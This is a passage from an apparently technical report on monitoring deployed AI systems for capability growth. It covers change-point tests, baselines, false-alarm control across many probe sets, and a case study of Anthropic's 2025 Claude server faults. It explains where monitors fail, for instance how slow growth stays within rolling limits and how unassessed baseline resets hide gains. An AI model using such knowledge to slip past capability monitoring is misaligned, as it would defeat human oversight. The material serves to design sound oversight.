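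Software can also generate new problems. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three leading models could reconstruct missing parts of its generated questions, as a model that had memorized them should. They sometimes succeeded, though much less often than with existing benchmarks, and the paper suggests that some generated problems may follow patterns that help a model guess. A learning system could pick up such patterns from the regular rounds and then also do better on fresh tasks from the same generator. The evaluator would need tasks from another source to find out whether the wider ability had grown.

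## What is the baseline when the system is supposed to improve?

If the control measurements rule out the judge, the harness and learned answers as causes of a higher score, the rise in ability is real. It may still be ordinary, because developers release updates to raise such scores. Classical change-point tests assume a stable period before the change, but a learning system may improve from the first round.

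### Fixed and rolling baselines

With a fixed baseline, the evaluator compares every round with the 30% measured in the full assessment. Unwanted alarms then become more frequent even if the system improves slightly and levels off. At a threshold of 5.3, the CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 45% raises an alarm about every 950 rounds if the system stays at 30%, every 100 rounds at 33%, and every 20 rounds at 36%. If the system keeps improving, the CUSUM will eventually raise an alarm.

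With a rolling baseline, the evaluator compares each round with the average of recent rounds, for example the last ten. The baseline then rises with ordinary growth, but also with growth that the evaluator would want to know about.

Suppose the pass rate climbs by one percentage point per round, from 30% to 31% in the first round of the ramp. From the tenth round on, the previous ten rounds have pass rates 1 to 10 points below the current one, so their average is 5.5 points below it. The next table compares two CUSUMs, each designed to detect a rise of 15 points above its baseline. It leaves out the noise in the rolling average.

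| Round of the ramp | True pass rate | Rolling baseline | Average evidence, fixed baseline | Average evidence, rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 31.0% | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 40% | 34.5% | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| 15 | 45% | 39.5% | +2.5 | −0.6 |
| 20 | 50% | 44.5% | +4.1 | −0.6 |
| 30 | 60% | 54.5% | +7.3 | −0.7 |

The system's pass rate rises above the fixed chart's break-even rate of 37.3% in round 8. The chart signals around round 11 on average, when the pass rate is 41%, and in about nine cases out of ten it signals before the pass rate reaches 45%.

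With the rolling baseline, the gap never exceeds 5.5 points. That is less than half of the 15-point rise, so the average round is evidence against a change even after the pass rate has doubled. Only a lucky run of scores can set off the alarm. By a standard approximation, this happens about once every 30 rounds, and the system reaches 45% without an alarm about 70% of the time. If the system improves by half a point per round, the gap is 2.75 points and such alarms occur about every 140 rounds, as long as the system would take to climb from 30% to 100%.

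A longer window makes the baseline lag further behind. For a window of w rounds, the lag is the growth per round times (w + 1)/2, so a 40-round window would trail the one-point ramp by 20.5 points and the chart would detect the ramp. But a chart with such a long window also behaves more like one with a fixed baseline and raises more alarms on ordinary learning.

Sudden steps are easier to detect. If the rate jumps from 30% to 45%, the ten-round average is still 30% in the first changed round and rises by only 1.5 points per round after that. Within five rounds, the accumulated evidence reaches about 8 on average, well above the threshold of 5.3. From the seventh round on, the average contribution is negative, so if the chart has not signaled by then, it will probably never detect the step.

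### Agents that keep learning

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares the two baselines on a simulated group of five learning agents. Each agent combined the language model GPT-4o mini with a memory of questions and answers. The test had 40 questions whose correct answers never changed and 10 whose answers changed from time to time, as with questions about the weather. Each agent started with a share of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others.

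Drift was a sign that the group was working properly, because the agents needed to keep learning. They stayed fairly accurate on the changing questions when they favoured recent memories and stored new answers to old questions. Otherwise, their accuracy on those questions fell to about 20%, the level expected from guessing.

To monitor the group, Helm and colleagues converted the agents' answers into vectors and measured how much the group's answers differed between times. They reduced these differences to a single number per iteration and plotted it on a Shewhart chart, with limits at two and three standard deviations from the mean.

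With limits calculated from iterations 100 to 300 and then held fixed, the monitored number drifted steadily below the old mean and repeatedly broke the lower limit, although nothing had gone wrong. With limits recalculated from the previous 200 iterations, the same system stayed mostly within bounds. The comparison covers a single run and gives no false-alarm rate. The method also used data from later iterations to compute each iteration's number, so it would need changes before it could monitor a system live.

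Helm and colleagues measured changes in the agents' answers, whether or not the new answers were better. The agents reached near-perfect accuracy on the 40 unchanging questions, so a chart of those scores alone would probably have levelled off. A capability probe with fixed correct answers likewise avoids drift caused only by changes in the world, but it still registers real learning.

The paper proves that a rolling chart can detect a lasting step only while the window still contains rounds from before the step. After that, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that the monitored numbers are independent and identically distributed while nothing is wrong, which the paper concedes was not true of its own simulation. The paper also argues that a CUSUM with a rolling reference has the same weakness. Any slow enough change can stay within rolling limits,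 which the paper proves for its own chart under further assumptions.

They only conjecture that no monitor can both adapt to legitimate learning without extra alarms and detect every harmful drift. An evaluator with information beyond the series of scores, such as a full assessment of one version, may do better than the monitors they studied.

### Looking for a ramp

CUSUM's log-likelihood ratio describes a step, so it isn't the best match for gradual growth. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) can test for a ramp instead. Suppose that growth began at some past round, and let y_j be the number of points by which the score exceeded the baseline in the j-th round since then. With normally distributed scores and a variance of σ², the best estimate of the growth per round is

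Σ j·y_j / Σ j²,

and the log-likelihood ratio at that estimate is

(Σ j·y_j)² / (2σ² Σ j²).

As with steps, the evaluator takes the largest value over all possible starting rounds. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, found that this kind of chart detects a true linear drift faster than the step version over a wide range of drift rates, and that it estimates the start of the drift more accurately.

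For the ramp of half a point per round, if every score matched its expected value, the GLR evidence would reach 5.3 in round 17, at a pass rate of 38.5%. The CUSUM designed for 45% would reach 5.3 in round 23, at 41.5%. The GLR's actual advantage is smaller because it needs a higher threshold for the same ARL. Its estimated growth rate also gives a rough forecast of when the system will reach 45%.

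The ramp chart still assumes that the score was flat at a known level before growth began. It detects gradual change sooner, but that does not help an evaluator who expects gradual change.

### A tolerated level

An evaluator can instead decide how much growth is acceptable and test only for growth beyond that. Heinrichs (2023) was an early advocate of this approach for machine learning in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*. He points out that with enough data, a test will detect even a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which is too small to act on. He therefore tests whether quality has moved more than a tolerance Δ from a target or starting level. The test looks for both rises and falls, since an unexplained improvement may also deserve investigation.

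The method fits a smooth curve through the recent scores and raises an alarm when the curve differs from the baseline by more than Δ plus a margin for noise. The margin accounts for dependence between neighbouring scores and for the evaluator's repeated checks. In simulations with a constant quality of 90%, the method kept false alarms below the intended 5%, while uncorrected repeated t-tests raised a false alarm in about 80% of series. Two CUSUM procedures also stayed below 5%, but they test only whether there is a change of any size, and they require a constant mean during the first period.

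In one of Heinrichs's experiments, a small neural network trained continuously on artificial data. As one of two classes became more common, the network learned to exploit this, and its expected accuracy rose from 95% towards 97.4%. That rise is a relevant change if the tolerance is 1 percentage point, but not if it is 3. A model with fixed weights showed no such rise. Heinrichs sets a finite monitoring period in advance, so he doesn't need to give later rounds less and less weight.

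In the running example, the evaluator might tolerate anything up to 35% and design a CUSUM for 45% against 35%. As with a baseline known only within a range, a threshold of 5.3 still guarantees an ARL of at least 200 rounds, but detecting a sudden rise to 45% takes about five rounds instead of two. The guarantee holds however the rate moves below 35%, so the system doesn't need a stable period. On the one-point ramp, the average evidence reaches the threshold in round 17, at 47%, instead of round 13, at 43%. (Noise brings both alarms forward by about two rounds.)

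The baseline can stay fixed while the model changes. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) monitored image classifiers that adjust themselves to new data while in use. They compared the average error of all versions so far with the original model's error plus a tolerance, usually 5 points. On satellite images, where the error rate rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance, the monitor correctly raised no alarm. On badly corrupted images, it raised one within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested.

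Those corruptions were present from the start. An average over the whole history reacts slowly to a late change, as does a running total that never resets. After 200 rounds at 30%, a jump to 45% would take another 100 rounds to raise the running average to 35%, even without noise. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their detection delays may be too long for some uses and suggest controlling the ARL instead of the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

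### An expected learning curve

If the developers can predict how fast the system should improve, the evaluator can use the prediction as the baseline. For example, if they expect a gain of 0.2 percentage points per round, the baseline for round 20 is 34%, and the CUSUM compares 34% with 49%. Growth that matches the prediction causes only the usual false alarms, and a sudden jump is as easy to detect as it would be against a flat baseline.

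The learning curve is hard to estimate. If the evaluator fits a straight line to ten early rounds, the slope has a standard error of 0.7 points per round, and the prediction for 20 rounds later has a standard error of about 18 points, which is more than the rise the evaluator is looking for. With 40 early rounds, the standard error for a prediction 20 rounds ahead falls to just under 4 points, but the system will have been learning for 40 rounds without a working monitor. Learning curves also bend, which a straight line can't capture.

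Even if the expected curve is correct, a chart that tests for departures from it will not flag dangerous growth that was predicted. Suppose the curve rises by 0.2 points per round and the system follows it exactly, going from 30% to 45% in 75 rounds. If 45% is the level at which stronger safeguards are needed, they are needed whether or not anyone predicted the growth. The evaluator therefore needs a fixed ceiling as well as the expected curve, which helps to detect surprises. It also matters who draws the curve, because a developer who predicts fast growth will see fewer alarms.

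### The last assessed version as the baseline

The third option is to use the last fully assessed version as the baseline and to change it only after another full assessment. An alarm then means that the evidence from the last assessment may no longer describe the system in use.

Medical regulators face the same choice when a manufacturer keeps updating diagnostic software. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several rules for approving updates automatically. Each rule required a new version to improve either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) without lowering the other by more than 5 points.

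In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated from version to version. A rule that compared each proposal only with the last approved version let both measures fall from 79% to about 72%. Researchers who test new drugs against existing ones use the term "bio-creep" for this kind of decline, in which individually acceptable losses add up to an unacceptable one. Rules that compared each proposal with every version approved so far kept both measures at about 78%.

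Comparing only with the first version worked just as well in that simulation but failed in another, where the models first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. The first version was weak, at about 70%, so later models could lose much of what their predecessors had gained and still pass. The models ended at 75% under this rule and at 80% under the rules that used later versions. A probe monitor could have the same problem. If the system has climbed to 50% and then falls to 40%, a chart with a baseline of 30% still shows a gain. A second chart with a rolling baseline detects the loss if it is sudden.

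Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic rule can control errors indefinitely and also approve good updates quickly. They suggest a comprehensive expert review every couple of years, with the automatic rule handling the updates in between. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that existing statistical protections against bio-creep hold only if the data distribution stays the same. A fixed probe set meets this condition more easily than a changing population of patients.

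This option can require frequent full assessments. A system that gains one point per round would trigger one about every 11 rounds. If rounds are weekly and each assessment takes four weeks, the evaluator would spend more than a third of the time assessing. Setting a tolerated level reduces the number of assessments, provided the assessment also covered systems somewhat more capable than the one it tested.

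### After an alarm

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in hospitals, an alarm goes to a quality assurance team that looks for the cause and chooses the response. The evaluator should decide what to do with the baseline based on the findings of such an investigation.

If the full assessment shows that the ability hasn't changed, the evaluator resets the statistic to zero and keeps the old baseline. A new baseline estimated from the rounds that caused the alarm would be too high, because those rounds were in effect selected for their high scores. When an alarm comes three rounds after CUSUM was last at zero, those three rounds must average at least 43%, even if the true rate is still 30%.

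If the ability has risen, the evaluator needs a new baseline from fresh rounds. Like the first baseline, it requires at least ten rounds and preferably 40, because estimation errors can shorten the ARL. Collecting them from the live system would take as many updates, and the system may keep learning during that time. It is better to run the rounds over several days on a frozen copy of the assessed version.

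The baseline must be the score of the version that the experts assessed, not the version in use when they finish. A system that gains a tenth of a point with every update, and updates every five hours, gains about 13 points during a four-week assessment. If the evaluator used the later score as the baseline, it would include 13 points of improvement that no expert had assessed.

Monitoring can continue in the meantime. The old CUSUM is no longer informative once it has crossed its threshold, but a provisional CUSUM can be designed for a further rise from 45% to 60%. It needs no extra tasks and would detect a sudden rise of that size in two to three rounds. An alarm would indicate that the experts' copy is already out of date.

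The greatest risk is resetting the baseline without a full assessment. Suppose that after each alarm on the one-point ramp, someone takes a quick look, finds nothing concerning and adopts the current level as the new baseline. The fixed baseline then becomes a rolling one that jumps from 30% to about 41%, then 52%, then 63%. Each report shows a gain of about 11 points, but none shows that the pass rate has more than doubled in 33 rounds.

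One safeguard is to compute two statistics from the same scores. The evaluator may restart the first after every alarm so that it can detect the next sudden change. The second always measures change from the last fully assessed version, and only a new full assessment, not a quick look, can reset it and clear its alarm.

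## How are false alarms controlled across many probes?

Suppose an evaluator monitors dangerous abilities with 40 probe sets of 50 tasks each, on subjects from programming to persuasion, and gives each set its own CUSUM with an ARL of 200 rounds. If the streams are independent and nothing changes, a false alarm occurs somewhere about every 200/40 = 5 rounds. We can divide by 40 because the waiting times are approximately exponential, and the shortest of several independent exponential waiting times is also exponential, as Xie and Siegmund (2013) note in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*. For a system that changes every five hours, false alarms would trigger an unnecessary full assessment about once a day.

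The evaluator can restore an overall ARL of 200 by giving each of the 40 streams an ARL of 40 × 200 = 8,000. This raises the threshold from ln 200 = 5.3 to ln 8,000 = 9.0. By the first-order formula, the detection delay grows from 2.1 to 3.6 rounds for a 15-point rise and from 18 to 31 rounds for a 5-point rise.

The streams don't have to share the false alarms equally. Halme and Koivunen describe thresholds of the form b − ln p, where the weights p add up to one and a larger weight means a lower threshold. If the evaluator gives one especially dangerous ability a quarter of the total weight, its threshold falls to ln(200/0.25) = 6.7 and its delay for a 15-point rise falls to 2.7 rounds. The other 39 sets share the remaining weight, and their delay grows only from 3.6 to 3.7 rounds.

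### Has anything changed?

If any alarm leads to the same full assessment, the evaluator doesn't need to know which probe set caused it and can pool the evidence. Suppose the system improves by 5 points on all 40 sets. Each stream gains 0.29 per round, so a given set takes about 31 rounds to reach 9.0, although the fastest of the 40 does so after roughly 12. The sum over all streams gains 11.6 per round. Because the sum is a single statistic, it needs to reach only 5.3, so one round is usually enough.

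Simple addition works badly when few abilities change, because an unchanged stream contributes about −0.28 per round, which nearly cancels the +0.29 from a changed one. The total rises only if at least about half the sets have improved.

Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, avoids this cancellation by computing a CUSUM for each stream and adding the results. Since no CUSUM falls below zero, unchanged streams can't cancel the evidence from changed ones. The streams may also change at different times. Unchanged streams still add noise, because some of their CUSUMs are above zero by chance, so the threshold has to allow for that noise.

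Xie and Siegmund reduce this noise by assuming that only a fraction p₀ of the streams has changed. If a stream's evidence since a supposed change point is ℓ, it contributes

ln(1 − p₀ + p₀e^ℓ).

With p₀ = 0.1, evidence of 1 counts as only 0.16, while evidence of 8 counts as 5.7. The evaluator adds these values across the streams and takes the largest total over all possible change points. Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, adjusted the formula to give more weight to evidence that is just strong enough to detect.

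Chan compared these methods on 100 streams of normally distributed data, with a shift of one standard deviation and an ARL of about 5,000. The average delays, in observations, were:

| Streams that changed | Largest single statistic | Mei's sum | Xie and Siegmund, p₀ = 0.1 | Chan, p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
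| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Watching only the largest statistic was fastest when a single stream changed, but Chan's method was almost as fast in that case and much faster when many streams changed. The methods differed less in speed when the streams changed at different times. In that case, for the same size of shift, Mei's sum took 11.9 observations to detect the change and Chan's method took 10.9.

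Chan also proved how the best possible delay depends on the number of streams that change. If fewer than ln(ARL) streams change, the delay is roughly ln(ARL) divided by their combined information. If more change, the delay grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of streams monitored. Above about √(N × ln(ARL)) changed streams, one observation is enough. For 40 probe sets and an ARL of 200, the two boundaries are near 5 and 15 sets, but these are only a rough guide because the theorem concerns very large numbers of streams.

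Detection takes longer when the size of each ability's change is unknown. Halme and Koivunen cite a bound for a common family of models in which K unknown new rates raise the evidence required in the worst case by (K/2) × ln ln(ARL). For 40 streams and an ARL of 200, the formula gives 33, about six times the 5.3 needed for the ARL itself. The bound is asymptotic, so 33 is only a rough guide, but it shows why an evaluator shouldn't estimate 40 rates separately. Shrinking all the estimates towards the baseline helps when many abilities change a little, and ignoring small deviations helps when only a few change.

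### Which probes changed?

A pooled alarm doesn't tell the evaluator which safeguards to review. For that, the monitor has to report particular probe sets, and some of the reported sets may not have changed. Statisticians measure these errors in several ways:

- The **family-wise error rate** is the probability that the report contains at least one unchanged set.
- The **false discovery rate** (FDR) is the expected share of unchanged sets among those in the report. An empty report counts as zero.
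- The **per-family error rate** is the expected number of unchanged sets in the report.

If a report lists 20 sets and one is listed by mistake, 5% of its entries are false. That may be acceptable if each entry leads only to a closer look at one ability. If each entry leads to a feature being withdrawn, the evaluator may prefer to limit the chance of any mistake.

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg rule of 1995. It sorts the p-values of K tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest s for which the s-th p-value is at most sα/K, and reports the first s. With 40 tests and α = 5%, the rule reports a single small p-value only if it is at most 0.00125, but it reports ten if all ten are at most 0.0125.

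*Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) extends this rule to data that arrive one observation at a time. The procedure suits an evaluator who wants to know which of 40 abilities a particular update has changed. It can stop running a probe set once the result is clear and continue with the others. Besides the false discovery rate, it limits the expected share of changed sets among those it declares unchanged. Both limits hold for independent streams and loosen by a logarithmic factor under arbitrary dependence. However, each test starts with a known update, and a monitor has to find changes at unknown times.

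### Why a finite ARL conflicts with the false discovery rate

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) proved in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that, when change points are unknown, any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case FDR of one. If no ability ever changes, a monitor with a finite ARL is still certain to raise an alarm eventually. If the evaluator stops and reads the report at that point, every set in it is a false discovery, so the false share is 100%. A longer ARL delays this report but does not lower the false share.

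The result is for the worst case over all change points and stopping rules. The share of false alarms can be far lower if some abilities have changed. But monitored systems commonly haven't changed, and it is natural to read the report when the alarm goes off.

A method that controls the FDR at every fixed time can still be likely to produce a false report at some point during monitoring. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested such a method, by Gandy and Lau, on 100 streams without a change. Its FDR was about 5% at observation times 100, 200 and 400, but in 91% of the runs it produced a false report at some time in the first 400 observations. The cause is the same as for the repeated 5% test on a single stream.

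A limit that holds at fixed times is still useful for a report scheduled in advance, such as a quarterly review. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) gives a method with this kind of limit, SHEREF, which lets streams join and leave. An evaluator could use it while retiring probe sets that have become too easy and adding new ones.

One could also require a low FDR at every possible stopping time. Halme and Koivunen point out that the chance of ever raising a false alarm on an unchanged system must then also be low, which makes the ARL infinite. As with a single stream, this guarantee makes late changes slower to detect.

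### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise that lets the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. They define **error over patience** as

error at the time of the report / expected number of rounds until the report,

and take the largest value over all change points and all stopping rules with a finite expected duration. The error can be any of the three rates above. If the error over patience for the FDR is at most α, a report that comes after 10 rounds on average has an FDR of at most 10α. With α = 1/200, that is 5%. After 52 rounds the limit is 26%, and beyond 200 rounds it says nothing.

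This guarantee includes the usual lower bound on the expected time to a false alarm. If the system never changes, every alarm in the first report is false, so the expected time to that report must be at least 1/α, which is 200 rounds when α = 0.005. To keep the FDR below 5% for any report within a year of weekly rounds, the evaluator needs α = 0.05/52.

The procedure runs one e-detector per stream, as introduced with CUSUM, and applies the **e-Benjamini-Hochberg** rule (e-BH) to their values after each round. The rule sorts the K values from largest to smallest and finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at least

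K/(αr).

It then reports the top r streams. With 40 probe sets and α = 1/200, a stream on its own must reach 8,000, but the requirement falls as more streams show evidence:

| Rank | Value of the e-detector | Required value | High enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 8,000 | no |
| 2 | 4,500 | 4,000 | yes |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,667 | yes |
| 4 | 2,100 | 2,000 | yes |
| 5 | 900 | 1,600 | no |

If all the lower ranks also fall short, the largest successful rank is 4 and the rule reports the top four sets, including the first. None of them would have reached a common threshold of 8,000. If all 40 abilities had changed, each stream would need to reach only 200, the same threshold as if the evaluator were monitoring it alone.

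Every stream in a report of size r has a value of at least K/(αr), so 1/r is at most α/K times that value. Each unchanged stream in the report adds 1/r to the false share, so the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the unchanged streams' values. By the definition of an e-detector, each of those values averages at most the expected time monitored. There are at most K unchanged streams, so the FDR is at most α times that expected time.

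The rule controls the share of reports that are false, so real changes make false reports more likely. On an unchanged system, the expected time to the first false report is at least 200 rounds. If four abilities have really changed, the guarantee falls to 200/5 = 40 rounds, because one false report among five is a share of only 20%. With the common threshold of 8,000, the guarantee stays at 200 rounds however many abilities have changed.

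### How the rule performed in simulations

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams with shifts of half a standard deviation, beginning at observation 101. They set α for an FDR of at most 5% in any report within 400 observations. In the runs with changes, they measured how long each rule took to have 80% of the changed streams in its report at once:

| Rule | False report within 400 observations, no changes | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
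|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Common threshold for 100 streams | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate charts, no correction for 100 streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| SHEREF | 6% | 77 | 68 |

e-BH detected changes about a fifth faster than a common threshold when there were 10 changes and nearly a third faster when there were 50, at the same rate of false reports on unchanged systems. The separate charts were faster still, but they gave false reports on almost every unchanged system.

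When 50 streams changed, e-BH produced its first report after about 29 observations, and that report included only two of the changed streams on average. An evaluator who stopped monitoring then would miss most of the changes.

A Bayesian method was faster than e-BH when its prior was right. It reports the largest group of streams whose average posterior probability of being unchanged is at most 5%. When the simulation drew the change points from the method's own prior, its first report came after 26 observations, compared with 53 for e-BH, and its FDR was 3.8%. But the prior gave each stream a 50% chance of changing, and when none changed, 95% of runs produced a false report.

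Identifying the changed streams also takes longer than detecting that something has changed. In a comparison with 50 streams and an ARL of about 1,000, half the streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations. The e-BH rule took 27 observations to raise an alarm, while the pooled methods of Mei, Xie and Siegmund, and Chan took 8 or 9. The Xie and Siegmund method and the Chan method had also raised a false alarm before the change in about 9% of runs, compared with 3% for e-BH, despite similar ARLs. An evaluator can use a pooled test to decide when to start an assessment and e-BH to decide which probes to examine. Because either test can raise a false alarm, the evaluator can set both thresholds for a longer ARL to compensate.

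### When the probes move together

The estimate of five rounds between false alarms assumes independent streams. But all 40 probe sets test the same model through the same harness, and one judge may grade them all, so their alarms tend to come in clusters. In the extreme case of 40 identical streams, each with an ARL of 200, the evaluator would see 40 false alarms at once about every 200 rounds. The average number of false alarms per round would be the same as for independent streams, but the evaluator would have far fewer incidents to investigate.

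The e-BH rule makes such clusters larger. If the streams were identical, it would report all 40 sets once their shared value reached 200, whereas the common threshold would require 8,000. The FDR guarantee would still hold, because it limits the average share of reports that are false, not the number of false reports that occur together.

Shared disturbances are the biggest problem for pooling. With independent noise, the average score over 2,000 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If server load also moves every set by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 4 points as in the noise example, the standard deviation of the average rises to 4.1 points. A pooled CUSUM designed to detect a 5-point rise under the assumption of independent noise would then raise a false alarm in about one round out of five. With the correct variance and a threshold of 5.3, it would take about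 seven rounds to detect the rise instead of one. Adding probe sets would hardly help, because the same disturbance would affect them too.

The evaluator can monitor the average over all sets to detect a change in the whole system or the whole measurement. The evaluator can also monitor each set's deviation from the average of the others to detect a change in one ability alone. Taking the deviation removes the shared disturbance, which reduces the noise in one set's score from 7.6 to 6.6 points. It also removes any real improvement that affects all abilities equally, so the evaluator still needs the average. If all 40 sets rise together, the evaluator should rerun the frozen model and regrade stored answers before looking for 40 separate causes.

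### Which guarantees survive dependence

The guarantees for e-BH and for the common threshold hold even when the streams are dependent, because they rely only on sums of expected values. However, each e-detector must remain valid when the evaluator uses results from all the streams to decide when to stop. While the ability measured by a detector's probe set is unchanged, the factor that multiplies the detector in the next round must average at most 1, given all earlier results from every probe set.

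A disturbance that affects all sets in the same round but is independent between rounds can satisfy this condition, provided each factor already allows for the extra variance. A lasting disturbance can violate it. For example, suppose the judge is lenient for days at a time, and the programming probes run on Monday and the persuasion probes on Tuesday. High programming scores on Monday make high persuasion scores on Tuesday more likely. The persuasion detector's factor may average 1 over all Tuesdays but more than 1 on Tuesdays that follow a lenient Monday, so an evaluator who waits for such weeks will produce more false reports than the guarantee allows. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an extreme version, in which one stream reveals another's next observation.

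*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) examines this problem for e-processes, which are related to e-detectors but have an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. Evidence that is valid within its own stream is also valid across all of them if the streams are independent, but the paper notes that this "rarely happens in reality". *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) shows that e-BH keeps its FDR limit under any dependence if every e-process is valid with respect to the same shared information. The evaluator has to check this condition when designing the factors, because e-BH can't correct for a violation afterwards.

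Dandapanthula and Ramdas also simulated heavy-tailed data with a correlation of 0.5 between streams. They used only the sign of each observation, so a single extreme value couldn't add much evidence. The FDR stayed well below 5%, and e-BH still detected changes faster than a common threshold did. The shared noise was independent over time, so the experiment doesn't cover a judge that stays lenient for a week.

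The fast pooled test's guarantee holds only if the streams are independent, because the test multiplies the 40 likelihood ratios in each round. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give a safer pooled rule, which raises the alarm when the average of the 40 detector values reaches 200. Its ARL is at least 200 rounds under the same condition as e-BH. But one or two large values usually dominate the average, so averaging is much less effective than multiplying at combining evidence from many small changes.

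### When only some probe sets can run

Running all 40 sets takes 2,000 tasks per round. Suppose the evaluator can run only 250 tasks, or five sets. The simplest plan is a fixed rotation that runs each set once every eight rounds. Fewer runs mean fewer chances of a false alarm, so a threshold of ln(5 × 200) = 6.9 is enough for an overall ARL of 200. A 15-point rise in one set then takes about 2.8 runs to detect, or about 19 rounds on average including the wait for the first run.

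An adaptive plan spends more runs on sets that look suspicious. Under one such rule, which Halme and Koivunen trace to Dragalin (1996), the evaluator keeps running the same set until its CUSUM reaches the threshold or returns to zero. If it returns to zero, the evaluator moves on to the next set. In the running example, an unchanged set usually returns to zero after one round. If the evaluator divides the 40 sets into five groups of eight and scans each group this way, a rough calculation gives an average delay of about nine rounds, half that of the fixed rotation.

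When only one stream changes, this rule is as fast, to first order, as a monitor that runs every stream in every round. That result holds in the limit of a long ARL, where searching takes little time compared with gathering evidence. With an ARL of 200, most of the nine rounds are spent finding the changed set.

Another approach is to run the five sets with the highest statistics. A few sets with middling values can then take up the whole budget, so each round researchers add a small constant to the statistic of every set that didn't run. With a constant of 0.1, a set at zero overtakes one stuck at 1.5 after 15 rounds. Halme and Koivunen report that small positive constants work better in experiments than none, but that the best value is hard to determine.

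Thompson sampling instead chooses sets at random, weighted by the posterior probability that each ability has changed. A set with a 60% probability of a change runs often, and one with a 1% probability runs occasionally. If the evaluator has no reliable prior, randomised Shiryaev-Roberts statistics can replace the probabilities.

Probe sets can also differ in how much information they provide about the same ability. A rise from 30% to 45% provides 2.49 units of information per round, while a rise from 10% to 25% on a harder set of the same size provides 4.6. Halme and Koivunen describe a method that estimates the current change from recent data and then chooses the measurement that is most informative about that change. It chooses at random at times fixed in advance, so that a wrong early estimate doesn't determine every later choice.

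Adaptive selection is compatible with e-BH as long as the evaluator uses only earlier results to choose which sets to run. A set that doesn't run gets a factor of 1 for that round, which meets the condition on the average. The evaluator can't wait to see a set's score before deciding whether that round counts.

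## How have such monitors performed on deployed language models?

In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made its Claude models give some users worse answers. The company's evaluations did not detect the problem, and it investigated after users complained. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates each fault, so a monitor can be judged against real change points.

### Faults that reached a small share of requests

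The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other, a compiler bug, could drop the most probable token when a model chose its next word.

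Users began complaining in early August, but their reports at first looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and made its first fix on 2 September, four weeks after the first fault.

A small probe set would hardly have detected the fault any faster. Suppose that each of the 50 tasks in the running example takes one request and that every misrouted request fails. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the pass rate falls from 30% to 29.76%, and a CUSUM tuned to that drop would need about 7,700 rounds to reach the threshold of 5.3. If 16% are misrouted, the pass rate falls to 25.2% and the delay shrinks to about 19 rounds, but the misrouting rate was that high only during the worst hour.

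Not all misrouted requests failed. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The results of 50 tasks run from one account would therefore have been far from independent, and an evaluator might have seen either no effect or a large one.

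Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on its production systems, where they can catch routing errors. It also added a check for unexpected characters. Such a check can detect a fault much sooner than tracking a pass rate can. A model that is working properly almost never puts Thai script into an English answer, so a single case is strong evidence of a fault.

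### A daily tracker of Claude Code

Anthropic's account prompted an independent group, MarginLab, to start a public tracker. Its goal, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, is to detect statistically significant degradations in Claude Code. Every day, the tracker runs the agent on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software problems. It calculates 95% confidence intervals for the daily, weekly and monthly pass rates and reports any significant difference.

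In late January 2026, the tracker showed a drop of about 4 points over the past month and labeled it significant. The claim drew hundreds of comments on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One commenter asked how a test with limits of ±14 points could distinguish a daily score of 50% from the 58% baseline. It can't, because with 50 tasks and a pass rate of 58%, a single day's score has a standard deviation of 7 points.

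The monthly figure has more behind it. The chart started on 8 January and the page carried the date 29 January, so daily rounds could have produced up to 1,100 results. Whether a fall from 58% to 54% is then significant depends on how well the tracker knew its baseline:

| Results behind the 58% baseline | Standard error of the difference | Drop of 4 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
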